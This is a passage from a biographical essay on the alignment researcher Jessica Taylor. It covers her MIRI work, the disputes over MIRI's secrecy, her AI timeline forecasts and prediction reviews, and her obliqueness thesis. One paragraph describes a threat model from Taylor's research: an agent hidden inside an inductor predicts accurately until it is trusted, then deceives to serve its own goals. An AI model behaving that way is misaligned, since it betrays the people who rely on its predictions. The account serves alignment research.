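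MIRI, like Taylor, reported little progress on the agenda. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* puts most of the agenda's research under two headings, error tolerance and value specification. On a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), MIRI rated its 2016 progress 1 on error tolerance and 2 on value specification, after predicting 3 for each. It gave the category that included logical uncertainty a 5. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that it had reduced its focus on the agenda because the work seemed "less obviously tractable" than its other research, though it still considered the problems highly important.

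One of the general lessons Taylor drew from this was to choose problems that one strongly believes are solvable. Such a belief can be mistaken, but it usually comes from some idea of how a solution would work, which a researcher can test by trying it. A vague feeling that progress ought to be possible gives a researcher much less to test.

Taylor also advised against relying on any single agenda, because every agenda then available, including agent foundations and "Concrete Problems", either contained practically impossible problems or ignored large parts of alignment. Taylor thought that anyone who solved the whole problem would probably do so by finding a perspective that no agenda yet offered, but that agendas were still useful. They gave newcomers puzzles to think about, divided the subject in a revealing way, and identified tractable problems whose solutions might change how researchers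 saw the remaining ones.

Taylor also became less interested in making research easy for outsiders to understand, which had been one attraction of a machine learning agenda. Such research can bring in more people and money, but outsiders are worse at telling good alignment research from bad, so working for their approval can lower the quality of the research. Taylor decided to do the research first and work out how to explain it later. Taylor still recommended the AAMLS paper to newcomers, provided they also developed their own view of how to solve the overall problem.

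### Leaving MIRI

By early 2017 Taylor was working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a problem with Solomonoff induction. The method considers every possible program as an explanation of its data, and some of those programs contain agents with goals of their own. Such an agent might predict accurately until the method relied on it, then make a false prediction that served its goals. The three looked for forms of induction that would avoid this. MIRI later listed Taylor's post "Some Problems with Making Induction Benign" among the discussions that led it to take up "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping a system's parts from working against the whole. This work probably influenced MIRI's later research more than anything Taylor did on the AAMLS agenda.

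MIRI's senior staff had concluded that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought, and in its 2017 strategy the institute announced some exploratory research that it would keep private at least until late that year. Its main reasons were that publishing safety research might help others build AGI slightly sooner, leaving less time for alignment, and that keeping the work private as a general rule would spare researchers from weighing the risks of each result. At the end of 2018, MIRI was still withholding many of its results.

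LaVictoire left at about the same time as Taylor, so the agenda lost two of its three original researchers. MIRI announced both departures in its July newsletter, where it also introduced four new full-time researchers, including Eisenstat. MIRI later said that the researchers on the AAMLS agenda had left "on good terms". Their departure was the biggest reason MIRI spent less in 2017 than it had planned.

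### The 2021 essays

Taylor said little in public about working at MIRI until publishing *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong in October 2021. A second essay, *Occupational Infohazards*, followed in December. ("Infohazards" are information that could do harm if it spread.) Taylor made several claims about how the institute operated and held the working environment partly responsible for a mental health crisis, though commenters disputed the cause.

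Soares, who had been Taylor's boss, replied to the October essay that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting events as Taylor remembered them, but that he recognised some of the conversations and felt Taylor had misunderstood or misconstrued him. Taylor had written that Soares often said "we" needed a plan to secure the whole future, which might involve using a limited AI to design the technology for copying a human mind into a computer. Soares answered that this was his best concrete idea at the time, though he was not very confident in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He remembered such misunderstandings happening regularly in their conversations before Taylor left. Taylor thanked him, added a link to his reply, and said that the essay had offered the plan only as an example.

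#### Secrecy between colleagues

According to Taylor, MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were instead supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

One commenter replied that this was normal in sensitive government and military work, where people often can't tell colleagues in the same small group that a project exists. The commenter didn't know how MIRI applied its rule, or whether its secrets needed protecting. A second commenter thought that an organisation should adopt such rules before it discovers something dangerous, since it may be too late afterwards.

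Taylor answered that MIRI's rule protected almost nothing, because it hid only who was working on a secret project, and nobody could learn much about AI from that. Researchers could have said that their project was secret without saying what it was. Because this alternative seemed so obviously better, Taylor inferred that the real motive was something else, such as controlling people by isolating them, though not necessarily one that any individual consciously held.

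Taylor is probably right that the milder rule would have protected the research about as well. The inference about motives is weaker, since organisations often adopt clumsy rules without any hidden purpose. A third commenter had the impression that many researchers liked the secrecy because it was simpler than deciding case by case what they could say. This explanation resembles one of the reasons MIRI gave in 2017 for keeping research private, but Taylor pointed out that the rule was compulsory.

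#### The unpublished forecast

Taylor also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when people would develop human-level AI. People at or around MIRI discouraged this, arguing that a serious discussion of the subject among LessWrong's readers would make AI arrive sooner and so be more dangerous. Taylor says there was a lot of pressure to accept that AGI was coming soon and that even talking openly about AI in the abstract endangered the world. The post would have resembled forecasting work that Taylor published after leaving, and Taylor invited readers to judge from that work how dangerous the post would have been.

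MIRI did have a general policy that could apply here. It wanted research groups to be cautious about publishing results that might hasten AGI. But the document that states this policy also includes MIRI's own rough forecast, a medium-to-high probability that nobody will have developed AGI by 2035. A detailed forecast could conceivably do more harm than MIRI's single sentence if it explained which technical advances were still missing. Even so, it is hard to see why MIRI could safely publish its estimate while one of its researchers could not.

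#### Judging the need for secrecy

Taylor's broadest criticism in *Occupational Infohazards* is that nobody could check whether the secrecy was necessary. MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors because it believed its work could affect the future of the world. It kept the evidence for that belief secret because the evidence was supposedly dangerous, and it also kept the evidence of that danger secret, so supporters had to trust the leaders' judgement.

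Secret knowledge can sometimes be checked. Taylor gives the example of mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, who kept their methods secret but proved they had them by winning public contests. MIRI's leaders could have made bets or convincing arguments about AI without revealing everything they knew. A critic replied that an organisation with MIRI's aims would never advertise knowledge of how to build AGI. Taylor answered that such an organisation then shouldn't expect anyone to believe it, including researchers whose choice of work depended on whether AGI was near.

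Taylor has the better argument here, at least about what MIRI could reasonably ask of its own staff. MIRI had published general reasons for its policy, but an outsider couldn't use them to tell whether a particular project was dangerous. Taylor also quoted MIRI's 2020 admission that the research it began in 2017, which had most excited its leaders, had made limited progress. That doesn't show that the secrecy was unnecessary, because work that fails to make AI safe could still help someone build it.

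#### The "AGI design" remark

In the most disputed passage, Taylor writes that Soares said in a conversation that the pieces needed to make AGI probably already existed and someone just had to put them together. By Taylor's account, he wouldn't explain how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged Taylor to work it out alone. Taylor thought this was a ridiculous thing to expect, and took it to mean that MIRI already knew of a design that would work.

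Soares replied that he hadn't meant that the necessary tools were likely to exist, and hadn't expected either of them to produce a workable design. Some commenters thought he had wanted a design whose failure would help guide research. Taylor objected that people had produced unworkable designs throughout the history of AI, so another would be no evidence for what Soares had said. A critic also noticed that Taylor's opening summary said Taylor had been told MIRI knew of a working design, although Soares never says so in the story. The current version of the essay refers only to what the exchange implied.

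The simplest explanation is a misunderstanding. Taylor's interpretation was natural if Soares used roughly the words Taylor remembers, but it isn't good evidence that MIRI claimed to know how to build AGI.

#### MIRI and CFAR

Some commenters objected that Taylor treated MIRI and CFAR as one organisation. One commenter who had worked full-time at CFAR from 2015 to 2018 reported paying very little attention to who came and went at MIRI. Another said that most of CFAR's effort in those years had nothing to do with finding staff for MIRI, although a few of its programmes aimed to steer promising people there. In 2017, for instance, the two organisations jointly ran a summer programme for AI researchers.

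The objection matters most for claims about responsibility. The rule against discussing projects was MIRI's, and someone who worked only at CFAR had no part in it. Taylor had acknowledged in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that responsibility was hard to assign, partly because many conversations included people from neither organisation.

#### The earlier years

In the discussion that followed the essays, Taylor recalled really liking both MIRI and CFAR in 2015 and 2016, despite many criticisms, and benefiting a lot from them. Taylor thought that things became bad in 2017 and hadn't recovered by 2021. In Taylor's view, MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and Taylor doubted that its private research was as good as its earlier public work. Taylor also allowed that personal disillusionment might have made the change seem larger than it was. One commenter, who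 expected AGI much sooner than Taylor did, also thought that MIRI had lost something important around 2017. Taylor still didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a PhD, and saw no reason to think that either would have led to a better career or intellectual life.

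## Forecasting, Median Group and independent writing

After leaving MIRI, Taylor could publish the kind of forecasting that colleagues there had discouraged. Some of it came out through Median Group, a research group Taylor called "my org" in 2021. The group had received some of its money from a re-granting organisation, which passes on other donors' funds. By Taylor's account, one of that organisation's representatives said the group was more likely to get funding if Taylor wrote fewer "accusatory" blog posts. Taylor wasn't sure whether to believe this, and wondered whether criticism might even attract funders by making the critic seem more important.

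### The insights model

Median Group built an interactive model of AI timelines and later released a new version. The model assumes that AI progresses as insights accumulate, meaning fundamental advances in understanding that let a system do more with the same resources. More computing power can also make a system more capable, but the group thought computing power alone could not sustain AI progress because it was too expensive and limited.

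A model of this kind needs to know how fast insights arrive and how many more AGI requires. Nobody knows how many, so the answer is a range of dates with probabilities attached. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how that works. Suppose researchers have had n insights so far and gain k more each year. Suppose also that the chance of needing more than x insights in total is n/x, so that needing more than twice the present number has a probability of one half. Then:

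P(no AGI within t years) = n/(n + kt)

With n = 150 and k = 2, the model gives a 10% chance of AGI within about 8 years and a 50% chance within 75. If we assume that researchers already have at least half of the insights they need, it gives a 50% chance within 25 years. The forecast can therefore depend more on a guess about how much is left than on the historical data.

It's also unclear what counts as one insight. One person might treat a new way of training language models as a single insight, another as five, and a third as mostly the result of spending more on computers. The model's biggest weakness is probably its assumption about computing power, since developers made large gains in the following years by making similar systems larger. Still, its assumptions were explicit, so people could see where they disagreed. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about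 how to do the most good, valued the model for this reason before examining its predictions.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Taylor published a more combative essay on LessWrong, "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor argued that social pressures push public estimates of AGI's arrival towards early dates, whatever the technical evidence. One pressure is financial, because a project that seems close to a revolutionary technology attracts more money than one that may take fifty years. As evidence that the distortion was widespread, Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected dramatic AI progress within ten years.

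If someone says that AGI is near but that explaining why would help others build it, nobody can check the claim. Taylor also thought the field treated its critics badly. The main example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that deep learning needed additions before it could reason. Taylor examined hostile replies to Marcus on Twitter and found that they mostly didn't dispute the technical point. Another explanation for the hostility was that Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for ideas others already held. One researcher Taylor had quoted agreed with much of the essay but said the quotation lacked context. Taylor apologised and added a link to the response.

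Commenters objected most strongly to the word "scam". One argued that the word accuses people of fraud, while Taylor was describing people who honestly report biased conclusions, as nearly everyone does. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows what it is. The same commenter said that most people he knew who expected AGI soon worked in nonprofits, so the incentives of technology companies didn't explain their views. Another commenter added that nonprofits and academics also have incentives, since an alarming new technology makes people want expert advice.

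The pressures also don't all favour early dates. Several prominent AI researchers had said publicly that AGI was far off, and people who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had reason to avoid hype. A critic thought one could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates. Taylor disagreed, but acknowledged that the original essay would have been very different, or wouldn't exist, if the technical arguments for early AGI had seemed any good. This admission is important because the essay explained why people might believe something false, but made little of the case that it was false.

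On secrecy, a commenter who worked at MIRI compared the subject to nuclear weapons, where discussing whether a bomb was possible could have helped someone build one. Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their probabilities for each date and say roughly how much of their reasoning was private, without revealing the dangerous part. This would have met much of Taylor's complaint with little downside.

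In 2021, Taylor still expected AGI later than most people around MIRI did and thought that many of them were wrongly frightened about the world ending soon, but continued to regard AI as a long-term risk. Taylor gave no year for AGI in that discussion, so later events can't strictly prove the forecast wrong, but they have made the essay look much weaker. Six years after its publication, one commenter returned to admit having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. The commenter now thought that the people promoting AI in 2019 had sometimes argued badly but were right that most people underestimated it.

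### The yearly prediction reviews

Taylor has also collected other people's forecasts about AI and checked them. Taylor's *2023 in AI predictions*, published on New Year's Day 2024, explains the method. Taylor sets an email reminder for the date mentioned in a prediction and revisits the prediction when the reminder arrives. *2024 in AI predictions* followed a year later.

Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts about AI, with a preference for specific claims about the near future because they are easier to judge. Most of the forecasts for 2025 overestimated what AI would be able to do. Taylor describes the collection as a convenience sample and notes that it isn't representative, since people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect a lot from that year.

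One of the failed predictions was Taylor's own, and it erred in the other direction. In 2023, Taylor considered a puzzle that asks for a sequence of 20 words containing a certain number of double and triple repetitions. Taylor thought AI might solve that exact puzzle by 2025, but probably not every similar one that people find easy. In the review, Taylor judged this prediction "False; I underestimated LLM progress, especially from reasoning models." (LLMs are large language models, and reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before answering.) This is the clearest public revision Taylor has made, although it concerns one kind of puzzle and not the date of AGI.

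Marcus did better. Taylor marked as correct his prediction that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. Some predictions were harder to score, such as Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor rated it "mostly false" because AI was far better at some things than at others.

True-or-false verdicts also leave out how confident a forecaster was. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025, but none did. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0 for something that didn't happen. Lower scores are better. McLau's is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50% but much better than the 1 for being certain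 the event would happen.

Two other optimistic predictions did not come true by their deadlines. One forecaster expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, but the highest score Taylor found was 37.2%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense" and didn't accept the number of lines of code as a relevant measure.

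### The obliqueness thesis

Many of Taylor's other essays appear on Unstable Ontology. Taylor lists decision theory, the foundations of mathematics, theory of mind and programming languages among their subjects. Posts from 2024 include an argument for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and an explanation of Gödel's completeness theorem. Another concerns the "consistent guessing problem", in which one must give a program's output if the program returns 0 or 1, but may give either answer if it runs forever. This is close to Taylor's work at MIRI on reflective oracles, which must also answer correctly in clear cases but may answer either way in unclear ones.

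The essay most relevant to alignment is about the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both defended it. The usual example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the thesis is right, an AI won't come to share human values just by becoming smarter.

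Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, concentrates on Yudkowsky's versions. The weak version says only that such agents can exist. The strong version says that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal involves no extra difficulty, beyond the difficulty of working out how to achieve it. Taylor interprets the strong version in terms of the length of the agent's program:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

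If this holds, no combination of intelligence and goal is especially unnatural. The opposite extreme, which Taylor draws from the philosopher Nick Land, is that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both in favor of an "oblique" view, in which greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones.

One argument concerns an agent's ontology, its picture of what exists. Evolution gave people desires for things such as food and social acceptance long before anyone knew physics. As an agent learns more, it may find that the things it cared about don't correspond neatly to anything in its new picture. Taylor compares this to having the wrong idea of a house's layout. If the true plan only adds detail, a preference about one room carries over easily. If there are more rooms and they connect differently, the agent has to stretch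 the old plan to fit the new one, and there may be no uniquely correct way to do so. MIRI researchers had worked on this problem, but Taylor didn't find their solutions satisfying.

Another argument is that beliefs and values are hard to separate even in an ideal agent. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is 1/3. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to them if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth 0 and 4. The umbrella has the higher expected value, 10/3 against 8/3. A second person thinks the probability of rain is 1/2 but cares half as much about what happens when it rains, so their expected values are 2.5 for carrying the umbrella and 2 for leaving it. Both are three quarters of the first person's. Because expected values always shrink by this same factor, the two people will always make the same choices, and an observer can't tell a difference in belief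 from a difference in values. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it would be odd for it to leave values alone. This is suggestive at best, as Taylor partly recognises, because some component of belief might also stay fixed as an agent gets smarter.

The most original argument uses logical induction. Some mathematical statements are undecidable, meaning that the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute them. Logical inductors can settle on different probabilities for such a statement, but each one keeps adjusting these probabilities to make them consistent with its other beliefs. If an agent's judgements about what is good behave similarly, they will change as it thinks, without all agents converging on the same judgements. Taylor found no clean way to divide a logical inductor into a part that reflection changes and a part that it doesn't.

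A commenter replied that these arguments don't refute the weak thesis, that an agent could have any coherent goal that fits a realistic picture of the world, even if some goals are harder to reach than others. This seems right, and most of Taylor's arguments address the strong version. Taylor thinks the strong version matters more for forecasting, because people need to predict which goals superintelligent systems are likely to have, not which are possible.

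A harder question is how much intelligence changes values. Taylor's rough guess was that the two are "3 degrees off", or nearly convergent, though she admitted it was unclear what the angle measured. One commenter guessed 60 degrees. The essay gives no reason to prefer either number, though the practical conclusions depend on which is closer. Another commenter argued that alignment remains as important as ever if superintelligent systems could end up with different values, only some of which people would endorse. Taylor disagreed, arguing that people have less influence over those values than the orthogonality thesis implies, and that present human values can't simply carry over to a superintelligence. But even limited influence could matter a great deal when the outcome is so important.

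In the same discussion, Taylor described a position far from Yudkowsky's. Taylor didn't treat aligning superintelligence with human values as a priority, didn't support a global shutdown of AI development and was "against AI regulation on the margin", but acknowledged not having a full argument for this last view. Taylor preferred to ask how people could use modest increases in intelligence, such as those that neural networks already offer, without their values drifting too far.

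### Executable philosophy

Taylor also reconsidered the programme behind MIRI's research. The reference page *executable philosophy* explains Yudkowsky's term for philosophy that people can use to design or align AI. Such philosophy must have concepts precise enough to help in writing a program, and must produce adequate answers within years or decades.

In September 2024 Taylor published "Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview". The essay treats the Sequences as an attempt to build a complete method of thinking from a few formal ideas, chiefly probability theory and expected utility. The method left some problems unsolved, such as how to reason about unproved mathematics or state human values formally, and agent foundations was the attempt to solve them. Taylor, who had been recruited to help, thought logical induction was real progress but that the group never came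 close to finishing. By the time of the essay, MIRI had closed its agent foundations team, and Taylor considered the agenda's failure beyond dispute.

Taylor was less sure what had gone wrong. The starting ideas might have been mostly right, and MIRI might have failed because of its strategy of hiring a few mathematicians and programmers to complete them. Or the ideas might have been inadequate. A third possibility, which Taylor associates with the writer David Chapman, is that no formal system can include all of good reasoning, because people always need informal judgement to decide when and how to apply the system. Taylor agreed that this describes the present but did not accept it as a permanent limit, and thought it too early to construct a replacement.

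One commenter objected that people were trying to explain the world mathematically long before MIRI existed, and that MIRI's failure to solve all the open problems in about ten years is little evidence of whether that attempt can succeed. Taylor answered that the essay was about Yudkowsky's particular combination of ideas, not mathematics or science in general. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't fully resolve it. A small team's failure shows that the problems were too hard for that team, and Taylor's own list of explanations includes a bad strategy, so the case that the institute's project failed is stronger than the case that the philosophy did.

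Others doubted that MIRI had ever set out to solve philosophy as a whole, rather than only the philosophical problems that blocked safe AI. Taylor pointed out that Yudkowsky saw most worthwhile philosophical questions as questions about how to design an AI, which makes the two aims hard to separate.

### Work since 2025

Taylor's posts from 2025 and early 2026 include several on consciousness, moral naturalism and how to measure intelligence. Moral naturalism is the view that there are facts about right and wrong and that they are part of the natural world. It offers one possible answer to a question Taylor left open in the obliqueness essay, which is whether any changes that intelligence makes to values are improvements. In that essay, Taylor explicitly declined to conclude that superintelligent systems would be morally good.

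The "Weighted Perplexity Benchmark", which Taylor posted in July 2025, is among the more technical pieces. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower scores are better. It is averaged over tokens, the whole words or parts of words that a model reads. Different models divide the same text into different tokens, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. One divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. Their perplexities are:

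2^(100/20) = 32 and 2^(100/25) = 16

The second model seems twice as good, although both predicted the passage equally well. Taylor's benchmark corrects for this, so a model gains no advantage from cutting text into smaller pieces.
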